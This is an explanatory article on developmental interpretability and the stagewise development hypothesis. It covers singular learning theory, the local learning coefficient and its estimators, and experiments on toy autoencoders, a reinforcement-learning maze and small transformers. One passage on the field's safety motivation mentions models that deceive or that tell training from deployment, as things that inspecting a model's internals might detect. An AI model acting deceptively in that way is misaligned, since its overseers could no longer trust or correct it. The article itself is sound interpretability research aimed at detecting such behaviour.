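# The stagewise development hypothesis in developmental interpretability

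## What does the hypothesis claim?

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its founding idea, the stagewise development hypothesis, is that much of this structure appears in sudden transitions, so researchers can understand a network one transition at a time. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed the hypothesis on 12 July 2023 in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post followed a first summit between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory (SLT). SLT is a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same function.

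The name alludes to developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps through which it grows from an embryo. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that inspired the programme, researchers usually try to reverse-engineer a finished network's features (the properties of the input that it represents) and circuits (the groups of components that compute with those features). The 2023 authors hoped to understand the finished network by following its structure as it formed.

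### Training, posteriors and phases

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. A loss function measures how badly the network predicts its data. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a small batch of examples, works out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, and takes a small step in that direction. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the loss as a height above the space of all possible parameter settings. A training run traces one path across this surface, mostly downhill.

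In Bayesian statistics, learning instead means assigning a probability to every parameter setting w and revising these probabilities as data arrive. The Bayesian posterior is the prior φ(w) multiplied by exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the n samples seen so far, and rescaled so that the total probability is one. As n grows, settings that fit the data badly lose probability exponentially fast.

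In the models taught in a first statistics course, the posterior narrows around the best parameter setting in the shape of a bell curve as data accumulate. SLT predicts that a neural network's posterior can instead concentrate in one region of parameter space for a while and then, around some critical number of samples, shift to a region that holds a qualitatively different solution. The shift comes from a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, which Watanabe's free energy formula makes precise. Simple, inaccurate solutions hold most of the probability when data are scarce, but complex, accurate ones hold most of it as the number of samples grows.

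Such a shift is a Bayesian phase transition. The term comes from physics, where a phase transition is a change in a system's large-scale state as an external condition crosses a threshold. For example, water turns to vapour at its boiling point, and its volume jumps. In the Bayesian case, the number of samples replaces temperature as the condition that changes. Deep learning researchers also use "phase transition" more loosely for a dynamical transition, which is a sudden change in loss and structure during a single SGD run. A main question in the post is whether dynamical transitions are related to Bayesian ones.

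### A working hypothesis and a conjecture

The post makes two claims that are easy to confuse. One, the authors' working hypothesis, is that enough of a trained network's knowledge and computation emerges in phase transitions to make these "a valid organizing principle for interpretability". They explicitly deny that all of it emerges this way. They don't say how much is enough, so no single measurement could settle the matter. The test is whether studying transitions ends up explaining networks well.

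They conjectured that most of the training phenomena that the deep learning literature calls phase transitions are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. They acknowledged that an SGD run is a single moving point, whereas a posterior covers the whole parameter space, and that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for an individual particle. They still expected a link because the geometry of the same loss landscape governs both the path of SGD and where the posterior concentrates. They reported having verified the details by hand in one family of very small networks.

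Either claim could be true without the other. Networks might build most of their structure in abrupt steps that have no Bayesian counterpart, or every abrupt step might have one while most structure accumulates gradually. The programme depends on both claims, since the working hypothesis is the reason to study transitions and the conjecture is the reason to study them with SLT. The conjecture remains unproven. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and one of the post's four authors, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD had no rigorous theoretical justification. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the two as "conjecturally related".

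The authors credit Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, with making the general case for studying networks as they train, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). The title mocks the habit of explaining a finished model without considering how it developed. A naturalist who knew nothing of evolution, she writes, could mistake a bird feeding a cuckoo chick for a gracious host. Parts of a network might likewise be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having been useful early in training but not by the end. Saphra recommends that researchers also run their analysis of the final model on several checkpoints, the copies saved during training. She adds that establishing causes requires intervention as well as observation.

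In a comment under the post, Hoogland said the main difference from Saphra's proposal was the emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. This emphasis also makes the 2023 hypothesis risky, because checkpoints can be worth examining whether or not anything sudden happens between them. More recent descriptions of the field retain this risk to varying degrees. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still states that the aim is to understand training as a sequence of phase transitions mediated by the geometry of the loss landscape. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a looser central claim, that many properties that are hard to analyse at one fixed checkpoint become understandable through the model's development. They treat transitions as one kind of signature among several, which brings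 the programme considerably closer to Saphra's proposal.

### Why build on transitions?

The authors gave three reasons. The first is that transitions exist. The post lists reports of them in language models, in the chess knowledge of the game-playing system AlphaZero, and in image models that learn in steps. It names two studies as its main motivation.

One of these concerns induction heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, that moves information between positions in a text. Induction heads let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B and A comes up again, they raise the probability of B. The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. The first copies into each position information about the token (the word or word fragment) just before it. The second uses this information to find the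 token that followed the earlier A, and copies that token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that these heads form in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models acquire most of their ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones, and the training loss shows a bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the bump came at a different time, the timing of the heads and the ability shifted with it.

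The other motivating example is toy models of superposition, tiny networks that have to represent more features than they have dimensions. During training, the share of a dimension that a feature occupies jumps between distinct values, and the loss drops when it jumps. The researchers who built these networks suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many such small jumps. If they are right, the lack of visible steps in a large model's loss doesn't count against the working hypothesis.

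The second reason is that transitions should be easy to find, because in physics some measurable quantities diverge at a transition. Large-scale order also emerges, and this order, which in a neural network might be a circuit, makes the transition interesting.

The third is universality, the idea that different networks develop similar structures. Interpretability needs such regularities, just as biology could not be a science without regularities like the shared arrangement of organs in individual mice. The authors hoped to connect this idea with the universality classes of physics, which are groups of quite different materials that behave alike near a transition.

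The last two arguments borrow from the theory of second-order (continuous) phase transitions. The posterior's jump from one solution to another is more naturally described as a first-order transition, like boiling, to which the physics of divergences and universality classes applies less directly. The analogy suggested what researchers could look for, but gave them little reason to expect they would find it.

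### What it is for

The motivation for developmental interpretability was AI safety. Many proposals for aligning advanced AI depend on inspecting a model's internals, for instance to detect deception or to tell whether the model can distinguish training from deployment. In its modest form, developmental interpretability would detect when structural changes happen during training, localise them to a subset of the weights and relate them to the structures already present. Evaluators would then know when and where to look. In the best case, developers could prevent dangerous capabilities or misaligned values from forming, or abort the training run when they saw warning signs.

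More ambitiously, the authors also hoped to read the history of a network's transitions as the general form of the "program" that the network ends up running, with the less universal facts it has learned as the content. This is similar to a correspondence in logic that identifies a program with the step-by-step record of its construction from basic parts.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold the safety case. He argued that a model changes slowly between transitions, so observers can extrapolate and have plenty of notice. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so transitions matter most for safety even if they account for a small part of what a network learns. This argument does not depend on the working hypothesis, but it does require detecting transitions in time. Murfet told another commenter that training and test performance lag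 behind a transition and that the measures from SLT had responded earlier in the toy models, but he did not know whether they would respond early enough to catch a structure as it begins to form.

By November 2026 this part of the programme had become less prominent, at least in outsiders' descriptions. Barez and colleagues describe the programme's primary goal as scientific explanation, and assign forecasting and intervention to a neighbouring approach they call Interpretability Across Time.

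### The local learning coefficient

Finding transitions requires something to measure. SLT offers a measure of degeneracy, which is the extent to which one can vary the parameters near a point without changing the loss. All neural networks have some degeneracy. For example, in a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, one can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it, and the network still computes the same function. Murfet calls this kind of degeneracy boring because it is present whatever the network has learned. The interesting kind differs from one solution to another, so it provides information about which solution the network has reached.

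The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, expresses degeneracy as a number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Take a minimum of the population loss, meaning the average loss over everything the data source could produce. Choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

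V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m a positive whole number, the multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume shrinks as ε to the power λ. A higher λ means that the volume vanishes faster, so that one has to specify the parameters more precisely to stay within the tolerance. In units of information, halving an already small error costs about λ extra bits.

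A loss with one parameter illustrates this. If the loss is w², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for w² shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, while the one for w⁴ shrinks only from about 0.63 to 0.2. Multiplying the loss by a constant makes the valley steeper but does not change the exponent. For a loss of 100w², the width is 0.2ε^(1/2), a tenth of the width for w², but λ is still 1/2. The LLC therefore does not measure curvature, and thinking of a low value as a "broad basin" can mislead.

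With several parameters the contributions add up, provided the loss is a sum of separate terms. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, work through cases like these:

| Loss near the minimum | λ | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 3/2 | three quadratic directions at 1/2 each |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | 1 | an unused direction adds nothing |
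| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 1 | a quartic direction adds 1/4 |
| w₁² · w₂⁴ | 1/4 | a product, so the terms do not add |

In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different probability distributions, and every small change of parameters changes the distribution to first order. Its loss is quadratic in all d directions around the minimum, so its LLC is d/2, half the number of parameters. Models that fail either condition are called singular, which gives the theory its name. Their LLC acts as a kind of effective parameter count and can be far below d/2.

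Suppose a network has ten parameters. One solution uses eight of them, a more accurate solution uses all ten, and the loss is quadratic in each parameter used. The solutions have LLCs (λ) of 4 and 5, so if the posterior shifts to the more accurate one, someone tracking λ will see the transition as an increase of one.

The 2023 post uses the term real log canonical threshold (RLCT), the algebraic geometers' name for the learning coefficient, rather than LLC. It proposes the RLCT as a detector alongside the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much the fit to individual data points varies across the posterior. Neither could readily be measured in July 2023. Finding the RLCT of a single model had typically taken serious algebraic geometry and, as Murfet told Filan, the work of one PhD student. Murfet had been very pessimistic about ever estimating it for large networks. Lau and colleagues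 introduced the practical estimator a month after the post.

### How the authors thought it could fail

Under the heading "Axes of Failure", the post lists four ways the agenda could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, with large structures such as induction heads forming suddenly but almost everything else forming gradually. They might be too frequent, so that some of the weights are in transition nearly all the time and researchers have no good way to choose which changes to study. They might be too large, each involving most of the model, so that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network at each transition. Finally, the structures they produce might be too isolated from one another for researchers to combine them into an account of the finished model.

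Only the first of these would falsify the claim that much structure forms in transitions. The other three would leave the claim true but of little use. The authors offered evidence against one of them, the worry about size. Networks can perform very well even when training is restricted to a very low-dimensional subspace, and pruning, which deletes many of a network's weights, often does little harm. The list omits the possibility that their own conjecture fails, with training having plenty of manageable transitions but SLT being the wrong theory of them. They did treat the conjecture as an open question, though, and made testing it an immediate priority.

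Murfet later said that the proposal had been quite speculative at the time, and its accompanying plan reads that way. The first phase was six months of sanity checks. The authors would finish their analysis of the toy models of superposition, do the same for induction heads, and then turn to a range of networks, from vision to code, whose final circuits researchers already knew. For each network, they would use the loss, the RLCT and the singular fluctuation to look for transitions, save checkpoints there, analyze the checkpoints with mechanistic interpretability methods, and compare what they found with the structures present at the end of training. New tools would follow in a second phase. They wrote that after the six months they should have a clear idea of whether developmental interpretability "has legs".

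## How is a transition detected, and does it work in toy models?

The first sanity check in that plan required a network small enough for researchers to calculate its LLCs exactly, predict when its posterior would jump, and test the prediction. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) reported such a check three months after the LessWrong post. The researchers also trained the same network with SGD, so they could directly compare transitions in the posterior with transitions during training.

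### The free energy formula

The prediction comes from Watanabe's free energy formula. Divide the parameter space into regions, each surrounding one candidate solution. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to the integral of exp(−n·Lₙ(w))·φ(w) over it, and its free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral. A lower free energy therefore means more probability, and lowering F by 1 multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7. Watanabe proved that for large n

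F ≈ n·L + λ·log n + c,

where L is the loss at the best point in the region, λ is the LLC there, and c stands for everything that grows more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior.

The first term measures inaccuracy. It grows in proportion to n because each new sample adds L to the total loss on average. The second term follows from the volume law that defines the LLC. Since n samples are hardly enough to distinguish between parameter settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, the term depends on the volume of settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest. This volume shrinks like n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ·log n.

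These two terms produce the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Let A be a simple, inaccurate region and B a complex, accurate one. At small n the difference in λ can outweigh the difference in loss, but n outgrows log n, so B eventually wins. If c is the same for both regions, they tie when

n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B).

The probability shifts quickly from A to B around this critical sample size because it depends exponentially on F. The formula holds in the limit of large n, but a transition happens at some finite n. Chen and colleagues doubted that theory alone could settle whether this mismatch matters in a given system, so they tested it.

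### From pentagon to hexagon

Their network is an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its six input features after passing them through a two-dimensional hidden layer. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2×6 matrix and b is a list of six biases, so there are 18 parameters. Each input has only one active feature, picked at random, with a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, points where its gradient is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth feature. In the 6-gon, all six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon.

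Each solution's LLC is half the number of directions in parameter space that change the loss, because the loss is quadratic in each of those directions. Rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, but the other 17 directions all change it, so λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, one can also vary the sixth arrow (two parameters) and its bias, within limits, without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874, of which 0.0556 comes from the ignored feature, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819.

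The formula without c then gives these free energies:

| Samples n | F of the 5-gon | F of the 6-gon | Which the posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.8 | 54.7 | 5-gon, by about 46 to 1 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 | neither |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | 6-gon, by about 27,000 to 1 |

The pentagon and hexagon have equal free energy when n / log n = 1.5 / 0.02055, or about 73, which gives n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which favours small weights. The hexagon has larger weights than the pentagon, so this constant adds 2.75 to its free energy and moves the predicted transition to n = 601.

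To test this, they drew samples from the posterior with a Markov chain method, using ten datasets at each sample size n, and grouped the samples by number of corners. The dominant solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

The apparently excellent agreement depends on a factor of two that the paper does not handle consistently. The stated probability model is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x, w)‖²), so its negative logarithm is half the squared error, but the calculation uses the whole squared error as the loss. Keeping the half moves the tie to about 1,010 samples, or about 1,320 with the prior constant. The paper describes the sampler as using the model with the half. If the code did so, the consistent prediction is too high by about a factor of two. If the code used the whole squared error, the agreement stands.

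The constant is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues simply assumed that the prior contributes most to it. If the half is kept, a constant of about −3 instead of 2.75 would put the transition at 650. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the posterior jumps from the simpler polygon to the more complex one at several hundred samples, but weaker evidence for the exact number of samples. Smaller versions of the network also behaved as predicted. With five features, the posterior moved from a 4-gon to a 5-gon. With four features, the 4-gon, which has zero loss, dominated at every sample size.

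### Opposing staircases

In the SGD experiments, Chen and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples and looked for transitions over training time rather than as the number of samples grew. They started near a 4-gon so that the runs would meet high-loss solutions early. Most of the 30 random seeds produced no transition. The appendix shows every run that had one, seven in all, besides an example in the main text.

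When transitions did happen, the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped, and settled on another plateau, and each plateau matched a polygon or a variant of one. The estimated LLC jumped at each drop, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". In a further 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior at n = 100, the plateaus again lay at the losses of known critical points, and the lower plateaus had higher estimated LLCs.

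"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis to explain the resemblance. If SGD moves from one solution to another in a dynamical transition, the posterior should have a phase transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. The converse, which the hypothesis doesn't claim, looks doubtful. The jump from pentagon to hexagon, the best-tested Bayesian transition in the paper, never appeared under SGD, although the posterior favours the hexagon at 1,000 samples. The jump may be too rare to have shown up, or a barrier of high loss may separate the two solutions.

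SGD produced eight other transitions. Chen and colleagues compared free energies and concluded that six of them probably have Bayesian antecedents, while their analysis of the other two was inconclusive. I would not give the count of six much weight on its own. A dynamical transition lowers the loss by definition, so if we ignore the constants, it has a Bayesian antecedent exactly when λ rises, and the staircases already show λ rising.

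The remaining evidence is also indirect. Exact LLCs are not available for the 4-gon variants with six features, so the comparison relies on estimates. Several of the predicted crossovers fall below 400 samples, where Chen and colleagues warn against trusting the formula.

The definition of a Bayesian transition is also broad, because it counts any swap in rank between two regions, even if a third holds nearly all the posterior probability. For example, one SGD transition leads from the pentagon to a variant in which the network always outputs 1/12 for the ignored feature. By the paper's figures, these two swap ranks at around 1,600 samples, long after the hexagon has come to hold most of the posterior probability.

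### Estimating the LLC

The LLC curves in these training runs are estimates, made with the method of Lau and colleagues. It measures how much the loss rises when the parameters wander near their trained values w*. The wandering follows a probability distribution proportional to

exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

Here β = 1/log n weakens the pull of the data, and γ, the localisation strength, keeps the samples close to w*. To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each SGLD step moves the parameters downhill on the loss of a small batch, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. The estimate is the average excess loss along the path, multiplied by nβ:

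λ̂ = nβ·(average sampled loss − loss at w*).

A quadratic loss shows why this works. If the loss is a·w² in one direction and γ is negligible, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβa), so the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, whatever the value of a. With d such directions, the total is d/2, which is the correct value for a regular model.

With γ included, the direction contributes nβa/(2nβa + γ), which is less than 1/2. For n = 1,000 and γ = 1, a direction with a = 1 contributes 0.498, but one with a = 0.001 contributes only 0.11, although the true LLC is 1/2 in both cases. A shallow direction can therefore look like one that the network doesn't use.

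Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units and for which a theorem gives the exact values. The estimates stayed close to these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. Exact values are known for few other networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper limits that can at least reveal estimates that are too high. In the polygon model, the estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.0 for the hexagon and 9.9 for the variant pentagon, against exact values of 7, 8.5 and 8.5. These estimates are 6 to 17 percent too high, even though Chen and colleagues had chosen the step sizes by hand and discarded chains that moved to a lower loss.

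### Problems with the estimate

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but researchers estimate it throughout training. On a slope, the samples drift downhill, their average loss falls below the starting loss, and the estimate turns negative. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that a perfectly straight slope with gradient g gives an estimate of −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which does not measure degeneracy. In five small networks that learned to classify handwritten digits, the estimate averaged about −3,161 after the first pass through the data and became positive only around the ninth.

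Chen and colleagues also got negative LLC estimates at very degenerate 4-gons. They replied that smaller steps reduce the problem and that the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. The plateaus help their case because the gradient there is close to zero. The difference in LLC between two plateaus is therefore more credible than the shape of the curve during the drop between them.

The choice of reference loss can also affect whether a network seems to grow more complex during training. When Cai subtracted the loss at the current checkpoint, the average estimate rose from 253 to 373 between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). When Cai instead subtracted the lowest loss on the sampled path, the average estimate from the same samples fell from 117 to 91.

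An alternative uses the variance of the sampled loss, which avoids the baseline, but random differences between batches inflate the result. Cai measured this noise by evaluating the same parameters on several batches, and subtracted it. At epoch 40 it made up 77.5 percent of the raw variance. The corrected curve reached a low between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose in all five networks, while the uncorrected curve kept falling. The rebound appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localisation scale, but it disappeared when Cai removed the effect of the slope, so it is reproducible but may not reflect a change in the LLC. Batch noise affects Lau and colleagues' estimator less, because that estimator uses a mean and the noise averages out. On a small network, they found that sampling with batches agreed with a slower method that used all the data.

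The sampler's settings also cast doubt on the estimates. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the quantity they estimate equals the true LLC for suitable values of γ, and they retune the settings for each size of model. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. Researchers usually respond by fixing the settings and interpreting only relative values. Lau and colleagues did this with an image classifier and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum during training were all associated with lower LLCs and better test accuracy.

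Fixed settings don't help if the samples leave the neighbourhood of the trained model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a case in which the model's loss was 1.379 before sampling and averaged 10.562 during it. Removing the loss gradient from the sampler gave a loss of 11.594, so the original path was close to a random walk. An estimate from such a path gives very little information about the landscape around the trained model.

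### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards instead of correct answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the free energy formula to this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best achievable, replaces the loss, and n is the number of episodes. Their proof covers optimal policies in environments where the outcomes of actions aren't random, provided the network can represent one. For suboptimal policies, the proof needs a further condition that has to be checked case by case.

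The formula predicts that the posterior moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Elliott and colleagues applied this prediction to ordinary training, where they expected regret to fall in sudden drops and the LLC to rise at each drop.

They tested it in a grid of 11 by 11 open squares, where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. In some episodes the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The typical run passed through three phases:

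| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The means come from 25 networks. Elliott and colleagues identified the phases from the mouse's behaviour, without using the LLC, so the rise in the means from one phase to the next is a real test of the prediction. But they chose the training settings for these networks to maximise the share of runs with two transitions. Across 12 settings, with 14 or 15 seeds each, every run skipped the second phase in two settings, and some runs did in a third.

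The result supports the predicted order but doesn't test the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because nobody calculated when the posterior would shift from one policy to another and compared that with training. Other theories predict a similar order. For example, researchers had already proposed that deep linear networks progress from simple to complex solutions because gradient descent passes near a series of saddle points.

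The LLC also fell slowly late in the third phase of every run, while the policy and its regret stayed almost the same. Elliott and colleagues think SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. This fits the free energy formula, which favours the solution with the lower λ when two solutions have equal regret.

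## Do small transformers develop in stages?

The polygon network and the cheese-seeking mouse have only a few solutions, so researchers could identify each one without the LLC and then check how the LLC changed. A transformer trained on text has no such list of solutions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead divided training into stages using only the LLC, then searched for matching changes in the model. It first appeared in February 2024, seven months after the LessWrong post, and remains the main test of the hypothesis in transformers.

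They trained two models. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. It has no MLP layers, which ordinary transformers have between their attention layers. Olsson and colleagues had already studied induction heads in models of this kind, which allowed a direct comparison. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

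The other model has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence contains eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights in the sum change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer them from the earlier pairs. This is a simple case of in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of an input to predict later parts.

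### Drawing the boundaries

The researchers estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and fitted a smooth curve to the estimates. They calculated the slope of this curve against the logarithm of training time, since the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. A boundary between stages is a plateau, where the slope is zero or close to it. They expected a more gradual version of the polygon network's staircase, with brief pauses in the LLC near each solution.

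At a peak or trough of the curve, the slope crosses zero and the boundary is unambiguous. Where the curve only flattens before continuing in the same direction, the researchers count a boundary if the slope falls below a tolerance they chose. In each model, the LLC moves in the same direction on both sides of two of the four boundaries, so half of the boundaries may depend on the tolerance. The amount of smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints also affect the boundaries. With these settings fixed, a program can draw the boundaries without further judgment.

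This procedure would yield stages from almost any curve with a few bends, so finding five is weak evidence that the model develops in stages. The case for stages depends on whether other measurements change at the same times.

### What the models learn

For the language model, they mostly do:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
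| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common n-grams, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads, in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | none found |

A model that knows only bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens, predicts the next token from the current one alone. The language model comes closest to this around step 900, when its predictions are within 0.3 nats (about 0.43 bits) of the best possible match to the bigram frequencies in the data. To test whether the model uses position, the researchers set its positional information to zero, which made a negligible difference before step 900 and raised the loss afterwards. During LM2 the model also becomes much better at predicting common sequences of three or four tokens, such as the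 pieces that make up "Python" or "honorable".

The researchers tracked the induction circuit with sequences of random tokens. In LM3 and LM4, two heads in the first layer increasingly attend to the previous token. In LM4, two heads in the second layer start attending to where the current token appeared earlier. The model's loss on the 500th token of a text also falls relative to its loss on the 50th, which shows that the model is using context more.

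The regression model also has five stages. In the first 1,000 steps (LR1), it learns to predict roughly zero for every y, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the earlier pairs. It learns regression in context by step 40,000 (LR2), while the estimated LLC rises by 149. Over the next two stages, which end at steps 126,000 and 320,000, the LLC falls by 12 and then by 44. The loss improves by only 0.12 in total, and the model gets worse at sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, shrink towards zero. The researchers found no significant change in the last stage (LR5), which ends at step 500,000.

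### How robust are the stages?

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. The LLC curves showed LM1 to LM4 in every language model, but LM5 split further in three of the five. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5. The procedure therefore finds similar stages in repeated runs of the same setup.

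They also compared the LLC with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures curvature. In the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four boundaries. The ordinary loss curve does better, showing the first two clearly. The LLC's advantage over the loss is greater in the language model, whose loss curve shows the boundaries less clearly.

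A one-layer language model fit the hypothesis less well. As in the two-layer model, it came closest to bigram prediction, began to use position and improved on common n-grams at step 900. But its estimated LLC had already plateaued at step 400 and then fallen between steps 400 and 900. The same development therefore marks the first boundary in the two-layer model and the second in the one-layer model, and the researchers did not closely investigate why. They also suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens makes the plateau after LM1 more prominent, because each bigram occurs more often.

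The evidence is weakest for the last stage of each model. In the regression model, repeated LLC estimates at the same checkpoint have an average standard deviation of about 4.2. The falls of 12 and 44 are much larger than this, but the final rise of 3.56 is smaller. For the language model, the researchers say the late estimates are too noisy to support conclusions about LM5.

### Results that fit badly

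The falls in the LLC are a problem for the theory, which in its standard form predicts that the LLC rises. The formula favors the simpler of two equally accurate solutions, which might explain the late fall in the mouse experiment but does not fully explain the falls here. An ideal Bayesian posterior would have favored the simpler solution all along, so it would not have concentrated on the complex one first. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient-based training could account for this, but they regard a full explanation as an open problem.

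In the regression model, the shrinking normalisation weights are one possible cause of the fall. When such a weight reaches zero, some of the weights that follow it no longer affect the output. If the loss was quadratic in those weights, a fall of 44 would correspond to about 88 of them losing their effect. But the argument strictly requires normalisation weights of exactly zero, and nobody knows how close to zero is close enough. The researchers' only explanation for the smaller fall in LM3 is a guess that it involves interactions between heads.

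The stages also don't correspond neatly to individual structures. The heads that will form the induction circuit start to read from and write to shared directions in the model's internal state during LM2, before any sign of the circuit appears in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The circuit therefore forms over three stages. Conversely, LR2 contains several changes with no plateau between them. Early in that stage, the model improves on the first few pairs in a sequence while temporarily getting worse on later ones.

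A more general weakness is that the match is a correlation found after the fact. The researchers drew the boundaries and then looked for measurements that changed at similar times. With many possible measurements and only four boundaries per model, some matches could be coincidences. The bigram result is hard to dismiss as a coincidence because the best fit falls close to the boundary. The results for stages LM3 and LM4 are less specific because previous-token scores rise across both.

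An earlier version of the paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The journal version replaces "Drives" with "and", which suits the evidence better. Hoogland and colleagues now describe their finding as "suggestive evidence" of a link and leave causation to future work. They present the two models as case studies and do not claim that other transformers go through the same stages.

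### Single attention heads

An LLC for the whole model can show only changes large enough to affect the total. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of a single attention head by holding all the other weights fixed. They could also calculate the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, to estimate how much the head had learned about that kind of text.

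They applied this to the same kind of two-layer language model. The curves for its 16 heads start out alike and then diverge. When they grouped the heads in each layer by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had classified separately. In the second layer, heads that memorise many multigrams (common token sequences that may have gaps) have the highest values, while heads that carry out a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, have lower values. This supports interpreting the LLC as a measure of complexity, although eight heads per layer is a small sample.

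Measuring LLCs on code gave a sharper test. Induction patterns are frequent in code, where variable names and syntax recur, so Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on general text. They expected the opposite for heads that had memorised multigrams uncommon in code. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads also had different LLCs on code, though their LLCs were almost equal on general text, which suggested that the head with the higher LLC on code had specialised in patterns typical of code. The researchers then disabled each head in turn and examined the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, more of these involved punctuation and special characters. The researchers had used the LLC to find a difference that they could check by other means, which was the use hoped for in the 2023 programme.

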